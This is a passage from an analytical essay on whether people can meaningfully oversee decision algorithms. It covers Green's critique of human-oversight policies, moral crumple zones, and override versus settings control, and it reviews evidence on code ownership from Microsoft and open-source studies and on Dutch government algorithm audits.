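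This is useful to a manager whose staff ignore a sound algorithm, but such an arrangement is close to useless as a safeguard, because someone who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can't correct one that is wrong by 40. The participants had no special experience and were given the same nine facts about each student as the model. An experienced merchant or nurse may have more to add, so the study can't show how much freedom experts should have.

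### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often assume that a person who can override an algorithm will protect the public from its mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that make some form of this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe.

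Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. The evidence he cites includes cases of people trusting algorithms too much and too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

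The usual remedies are disappointing. Explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, but does not eliminate it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a basic difficulty in 1983. An organisation typically adopts an algorithm because it performs better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its work, which gets harder as algorithms improve.

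Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human role is not genuine. This could make decisions less accurate. Suppose an algorithm gets three yes-or-no decisions in every 100 wrong, and a manager expects reviewers to disagree with it ten times to show that they are paying attention. Even a reviewer who caught all three errors would have to reverse seven correct decisions to reach ten.

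Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, since the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence and raises the concerns that troubled the court if it does. This seems slightly unfair, because the court could consistently let a score influence some sentences and uphold one in which it made no difference. But Green is right that the ruling offers judges very little guidance on how much weight to give the score.

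One reply to Green is that some overseers do catch errors. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistakes by a tool that scores families' risk. The retail experiments, most of which appeared after his survey, also had more mixed results than those in his survey. But they measured profits, which are easier to agree on than justice. For example, a judge who detains more people than an algorithm recommends may be biased, or may be giving more weight to a danger the algorithm wasn't built to predict.

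Another reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person who can respond, even if the error rate stays the same. Green accepts that individual justice can require human judgement, but he objects to using that judgement to justify an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own.

Better design may help too. Green mentions experiments in which results improved when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. He expects such measures to help somewhat but not to solve the problem.

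Green proposes replacing case-by-case oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would probably keep out some bad systems, but it is untested. It also focuses on adoption, so an agency would still need an owner to notice if the original justification no longer held.

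### Operators who take the blame

When oversight fails, the person closest to the decision is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

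One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape without the operators realising. A light on their panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators had training and authority but lacked information about results.

Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that produced the system and the police chief both blamed the officers, with the chief saying that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had far more say than the detective in whether the police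 used it.

Operators can still deserve some blame. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, and a detective who knows that a match is only a lead has a duty to check it. Operators would also have less reason to be careful if they were never accountable. It is fairer to match responsibility to control, so that the detective answers for making an arrest without enough evidence and the chief answers for giving the detective an unreliable system.

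Elish's argument also applies to ownership. A hospital could name a department head as the owner of 60 alert thresholds, give her no analyst and no access to the vendor's settings, and regard the problem as solved. She would then be a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. An employee in that position should be able to refuse the role, or at least put in writing what they would need to do the job.

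### Control of settings or control of cases

If people are often poor at correcting single decisions, they might do better to control an algorithm's settings and seldom override individual cases. Unlike a reviewer with a queue of payments, an owner choosing a threshold can take a week, look at hundreds of results and ask a colleague to check the reasoning.

Organisations can put a lot of effort into individual forecasts while neglecting a setting that affects all of them. In some of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, the software used only the last three years of sales data, and sometimes only the last six months, because staff believed that older trends no longer applied. There was no evidence that anyone had tested this belief, and too little data would have made many of the forecasts worse. One of the companies held 17 meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time,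 to review and adjust forecasts.

The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but the forecasters were often trying to make sure that shops rarely ran out, rather than to predict the most likely sales. They would raise a forecast of 500 units to 550, for example. The company had never decided how often it was willing to run out, so the forecasters were in effect choosing the safety stock by hand, one product at a time.

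The two experiments with merchants give limited support to the same conclusion. Overriding the software's decisions reduced profits and adjusting its inputs raised them, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of control. The tasks differed too, since merchants in the first experiment decided whether to keep products in stores, while those in the second predicted demand. A forecast for one product is also somewhere between a setting and a case, because it guides stock in many stores but a merchant has to judge each product separately.

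A simple calculation shows what an organisation would need to measure. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 of them wrong, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If reviewers override n decisions and are right in a share q of them, the number of errors falls by:

n × (2q − 1)

Overrides reduce errors only if reviewers are right more than half the time when they disagree with the algorithm. If they override 800 decisions and are right in 45% of them, they correct 360 errors and introduce 440, which raises the total from 500 to 580. If they override only when they have a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, they might change 100 decisions and be right in 90 of them, which lowers the total from 500 to 420. If 200 of the original 500 errors come from one badly chosen threshold, the owner could remove most of them by changing it.

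Governing by settings avoids several errors that people make when deciding individual cases. A threshold doesn't become more lenient by the end of a long meeting, and it gives two people with the same score the same result. However, a mistake in a setting affects everyone the system is applied to, as with the overlays alleged at Zillow. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish the "retail bias" of individual decision makers, which affects only the people they deal with, from the "wholesale bias" of an automated system.

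Some errors are visible only to a person looking at the case:

- **A fact that isn't in the data.** A customer phones to explain that the large payment is a deposit on a house.
- **A mistake in one record.** A nurse sees that the weight on the screen can't belong to the patient in the bed.
- **A situation too rare to have a rule.** A family applies for a benefit the week after a fire has destroyed all its documents.

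Catching absurd outputs only partly depends on human oversight. *Believing in Analytics* mentions a textbook that pricing algorithms pushed to $23 million, and thousands of products that software priced at one penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have stopped them, but maximum and minimum prices would have too, and such limits work at night and on every product. Zalando's algorithm, for example, limits how large a discount can be and how much a price can change in a week. A person is still needed to catch absurd outputs that nobody thought to set a limit for.

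The evidence therefore favours a rule that lets staff override the algorithm when they can name relevant information that it didn't have. For example, they could override it because the customer has confirmed the payment, but not just because the score looks too high. Pausing a decision should be easier than reversing it, especially where the algorithm's action can't be undone. The rule would also have to allow for experienced staff who notice something wrong before they can explain it. They could ask a colleague for a second opinion instead of inventing a reason.

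The reasons are also useful to the owner, but only if someone writes them down. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record their reasons for adjusting forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. With a proper record, the bank's overseer could release the first few ticket payments by hand, notice that the reason was the same each time, and change the threshold.

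An owner who never looks at cases will eventually lose the knowledge needed to choose settings, since people's skills tend to deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their work. Reading a small random sample of cases each week can help the owner stay familiar with how the system behaves. If 5% of decisions have started to go wrong in a new way, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The owner also needs enough time each week to find out how the sampled cases turned out.

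## Evidence that ownership improves how systems work

Sampling cases, reviewing settings and keeping records takes time that the organisation could use for other work, so it matters whether the algorithms work better as a result. Failures such as Knight Capital's show how the lack of an owner can lead to harm, but not how often it does or whether an owner would have prevented it.

### What case studies leave out

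Suppose a researcher collects 25 failures that wrong settings caused at one firm, and finds that 20 of the settings had no owner. That looks like strong evidence for ownership, but it fits both of these hypothetical firms, each with 1,000 settings:

| | Settings | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, no owner | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| First firm, owner | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Second firm, no owner | 200 | 20 | 10% |
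| Second firm, owner | 800 | 5 | 0.6% |

Ownership makes no difference at the first firm, but at the second, settings without an owner fail 16 times as often as those with one. To tell the two firms apart, the researcher would need to know which of the 975 settings that did not fail had owners, and accident reports do not cover those settings. Hindsight adds to the problem because, after a failure, investigators look for someone who should have prevented it and notice if there was no such person. They never check working settings in this way.

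Even a full count would leave some doubt, because a hospital that names owners probably also has more analysts and newer software. A hospital group with 200 unowned alert thresholds could address this with an experiment. It would pick 100 at random and give each one an owner with authority to change it and an hour a month to check it. A year later, reviewers who didn't know which thresholds had owners would check all 200. If 30% of the unowned thresholds and 15% of the owned ones had gone wrong, a trial of this size would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference.

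A still better trial would add a third group, in which a central team spent the same number of hours checking the thresholds but nobody was answerable for them. Without this group, any benefit might come mostly from the attention rather than from ownership. No trial of this kind seems to have been published. The closest measured evidence is about computer code, because software companies record who changed each file and which files later needed repair.

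### Windows Vista and Windows 7

In 2011 Bird, Nagappan and colleagues published *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, a study of two versions of Microsoft Windows. They treated each compiled program or library file as one component and calculated each developer's share of its changes. A developer with less than 5% of the changes was a minor contributor, and one with more was a major contributor. They defined a component's "ownership" as the largest share held by any one developer. If one engineer made 60 of 100 changes, a second made 37 and three others made one each, the component had 60% ownership, two major contributors and three minor ones.

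They then compared these measures with the number of failures before and after release. Wilson (2011) reproduces the correlations in a review also called *Don't Touch My Code!*. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking components by the measure gives the same order as ranking them by failures, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
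|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| All contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Largest single share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the component | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The values in the last column are all low because many Windows 7 components had no reported failures yet. Larger components have more contributors and also more bugs, so Bird and colleagues controlled for size and other known influences on quality. Components with more minor contributors still had more failures in both versions of Windows.

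The table shows most strongly that components tend to fail more when many people each make a few changes. The number of minor contributors had a much stronger link with failures than the largest contributor's share, which is the measure closest to having an owner. For Windows 7 after release, the link between failures and the largest share was not statistically significant. People often cite these results as evidence that code needs an owner, but they support that claim less strongly.

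The direction of cause is also uncertain. A component's difficulty may explain both why it needs help from many specialists and why it has many bugs. Bird and colleagues found that failures were much harder to predict when they removed data about minor contributions. The code itself stayed the same, so this showed only that the data were informative. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, nevertheless describe the finding as showing that removing such contributions can improve the software.

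### Later studies of code

Greiler and colleagues repeated the analysis on six releases of four Microsoft products: Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows. They confirmed the link for every product, using single files and directories, which are much smaller than the components in the first study. Files in which nobody had made at least half of the changes averaged six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. The researchers excluded bug fixes when counting contributions, which deals with one form of reverse causation, where a buggy file has many contributors because many people have repaired it.

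They also trained a model to identify directories with bugs using only ownership measures. About three-quarters of the directories it flagged had needed a fix, and it flagged about 60% of all the directories that had needed one. A comparison model that used only the number of changes did far worse, although its precision was exactly 0.19 for every release, which looks odd.

The link was weaker in open-source software. In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc studied seven Java projects, including Eclipse and Apache components. The correlation between minor contributors and faults was above 0.5 in at most three of the seven. Once they controlled for size, it was below 0.5 in all seven. In the core of Eclipse's Java tools, for example, it fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

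One result suggests that the ownership measure is fragile. When Foucault and colleagues counted changes since the last release of a project called Equinox, packages whose top contributor made a larger share of the changes had more faults, with a correlation of 0.6. When they counted changes over the project's whole history, the correlation was −0.49.

In a second study, *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015) examined seven more projects in six programming languages. They read the changes manually to identify bug fixes, because automatic methods make many mistakes. They found a link between ownership and bug fixes, but the number of minor contributors added almost no information beyond the total number of developers, and the other ownership measures added little beyond module size and the number of changes. In one set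 of results, the correlation between minor contributors and bug fixes ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, and it fell to between 0.28 and 0.55 when they counted bug fixes relative to module size.

The difference from Microsoft may be due to how volunteers work. In these projects, between 50% and 79% of developers were only ever minor contributors, whereas most Windows developers were major contributors to at least one component. Core developers may also carefully check the small changes that occasional contributors send.

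However, a later study at a company also failed to find the pattern. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) analysed nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian firm that provides secure messaging for doctors and dentists. It found a strong link between bugs and the number of major contributors, but not between bugs and either minor contributors or the total number of developers. Brightsquid is tiny compared with Microsoft, and only 52 developers had worked on its projects, so this could reflect how small teams work.

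Some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of "ownership". Koana and colleagues found 28 in the research. Only three of the 79 papers they reviewed had published both code and data. *Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that studies conflict partly because some count changes and others count lines. These differences can make it unclear which side a study supports. Rahman and Devanbu traced faults to individual lines in a 2011 study. Bird and colleagues described its findings as similar to their own, but Foucault and colleagues cite it for the opposite view because faulty code tended to be the work of a single developer.

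Most of these measures also don't count people who look after code without writing it. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* that reviewers often suggest a different solution, but measures based on authorship leave them out. An owner who approves every change but makes none would not appear in the Windows data.

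### From code to settings

The Microsoft results on code suggest that mistakes will be more common if five departments can change a setting, such as a fraud threshold, and few of the editors understand it. That is a reason to restrict editing and to have someone knowledgeable review changes, as Bird and colleagues recommended for minor contributors.

Ownership measures based on who made each change are much less informative about neglected settings. If an analyst entered an alert threshold in 2019 and nobody has changed it since, the analyst made 100% of the changes and there are no minor contributors. The threshold would appear perfectly owned even if the analyst left years ago. Greiler and colleagues recognised a similar problem with files that had changed only once, and ran a separate analysis without them.

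Code and settings also fail in different ways. Bugs mostly enter code when somebody changes it, but a setting left unchanged can become wrong through drift. A bug count would also miss many bad settings, since a threshold that produces too many false alarms is not a software error. Greiler and colleagues included changes to product configuration files, some of which presumably contained settings, but they didn't report separate results for those files.

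### Audits and surveys

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine met all its basic requirements. According to the court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), these three assessed medical fitness to drive, matched traffic fines to number plates and checked benefit payments.

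Two of the six that failed had a clear ownership problem. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could have led to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

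This is limited evidence. Six of the nine algorithms failed, so there was about a 42% chance that any two picked at random would both have failed (6/9 × 5/8). The comparison is also partly circular. The full report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, as the court is known in Dutch, assesses governance and accountability alongside data, privacy, IT management and ethics, so an organisation with unclear responsibilities would be rated lower for that alone. The auditors mainly checked whether organisations controlled their algorithms properly, and did not measure whether those with clearer responsibilities made fewer wrong decisions. They also chose the nine algorithms partly for their risk and impact on the public, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be generalised to all government algorithms.

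The minister responsible for digital policy promised action, but the audit office called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that in a later, broader count, the audit office found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, of which 120 were in regular use. About half had not had a proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. These figures don't show whether the six failing algorithms improved, or whether assigning responsibility helped any of them.

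Surveys have similar limits. Chang and colleagues' survey of US hospitals describes how hospitals divide the work of evaluating models, but not how well the models perform. Even with performance data, it would be difficult to compare hospitals with and without an accountable entity, because nearly all named at least one.

Jonsson's survey of manufacturers and distributors is more relevant because it covered settings, but it measured how companies set and reviewed them, which they can do without a named owner. In the study by Hedvall and colleagues, companies gave high ratings to problems with responsibilities. These ratings are useful testimony from people who do the work, but they can't show that clearer responsibilities would have improved stock levels.

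### The case for collective ownership

Some software developers think one owner per component is a mistake. In extreme programming, a method Kent Beck promoted in the 1990s, the whole team shares the code. The open-source advocate Eric Raymond made a related argument, which he called Linus's Law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". On this view, more contributors find and fix bugs sooner. Jenkins, one of the open-source projects in the second study by Foucault and colleagues, lets its core developers choose their own tasks.

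Relying on one owner also has practical drawbacks, because knowledge can be hard to get from that person and can be lost when they leave. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed and interviewed developers for *Maintaining Mental Models* and found that many problems arose because important knowledge about code existed only in people's memories. Colleagues had to work it out again from the code or interrupt whoever remembered. The same problem can arise with an alert threshold if only its owner knows why it is set at 5%.

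A single owner can also become a bottleneck. Bird and colleagues acknowledged this on their opening page, reproduced in Bacchelli's lecture slides, *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*. They wrote that if ownership had little effect on quality, companies could remove the bottlenecks created by having one person in charge of each component. If an owner is away for 30 of 250 working days, a request has a 12% chance of arriving when nobody can approve it. With a deputy who is away equally often, but at unrelated times, the chance is about 1.4%.

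Owners can be defensive about their earlier choices, and can block a change by being slow to reply. A group might be more willing to admit that a value is wrong, because each member has less to lose.

One person can be answerable for a system that many people change. Microsoft's Office group discouraged strong ownership and let engineers work on many different files, but made sure that an expert in the area knew about and approved each change. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, similarly required a module's owner to review and approve contributions from others. Greiler and colleagues recommend assigning an owner where accountability is unclear, but add that the owner need not be the only person allowed to make changes.

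They also distinguish collective ownership, where a group shares the work and its responsibilities are clear, from non-ownership, where several people make changes and hardly anyone takes responsibility for the result. The Office engineers they interviewed were mostly relaxed about files they knew many people shared, but worried about files that more people were changing than they had expected. The figure of six times as many bugs covers both kinds of file. If most of those bugs were in files that nobody looked after, the result would support having clear responsibility more than having a single main author.

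Some teams may not need to name one person as answerable. Ahlgren and colleagues define an owner as a set of people who take responsibility for an asset, and treat the asset as unowned only if the set is empty. Three people who sit together and check a threshold every Monday could manage well by sharing ownership this way. If the team were twelve people in four offices, each might assume that somebody else was checking, so a named person becomes more useful as the group grows and its members talk less.

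### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

An algorithm can work without an owner, and probably a great many do. The alert for smokers that miscounted a new nasal spray had worked correctly as long as its drug list was right, whether or not anybody was responsible for reviewing it. Software can also keep some settings accurate by recalculating them.

It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that somebody has to decide how to trade one kind of error against another when conditions or aims change. But that could be a committee, a close-knit team, or a manager who steps in once and never looks at the setting again.

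Ownership is not sufficient either. Two Sigma's models had developers who knew them well, and one of those developers allegedly misused that position. In the Microsoft study, ownership measures failed to identify about 40% of the directories with bugs, so bugs were common even where the pattern of contributions did not predict them. An owner can also lack authority, time or information, or have all three and still make a bad decision. In the override studies, capable people with authority over individual decisions often made those decisions worse.

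The argument that ownership helps when conditions change is mainly that an owner corrects a wrong setting sooner. Suppose an owner reviews an alert threshold every six months and always notices if it has gone wrong. If a change could come at any time, the threshold stays wrong for 13 weeks on average. Suppose that without an owner it stays wrong for two years, until somebody notices by chance. If conditions make the threshold wrong once every four years, the owner prevents about 23 weeks of bad alerts a year on average. If that happens only once every 50 years, the owner prevents less than two weeks a year and may not be worth the trouble.

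The claim that ownership improves how systems work is plausible and has some indirect support, but nobody has tested it properly. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, the faults that nobody was watching for lasted more than two years, and Jonsson's survey linked frequent reviews to better planning. But neither source compares similar settings with and without owners, and the code studies are mostly about a different kind of failure.

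Hospitals may already have the records for a better test. If ownership helps mainly when conditions change, owned and unowned settings should perform about equally well in stable periods and differ most after a sudden change. Alert volumes rose at many hospitals in spring 2020, and Michigan Medicine, which had a standing committee, paused its sepsis alerts within about a month of its first COVID-19 admission. Researchers could compare how long other hospitals took to pause or adjust their alerts, separating those where someone had authority over the threshold before the pandemic from those where no one did. They would need to account for how severely the pandemic affected each hospital, and to include hospitals that reviewed their alerts and rightly left them unchanged.
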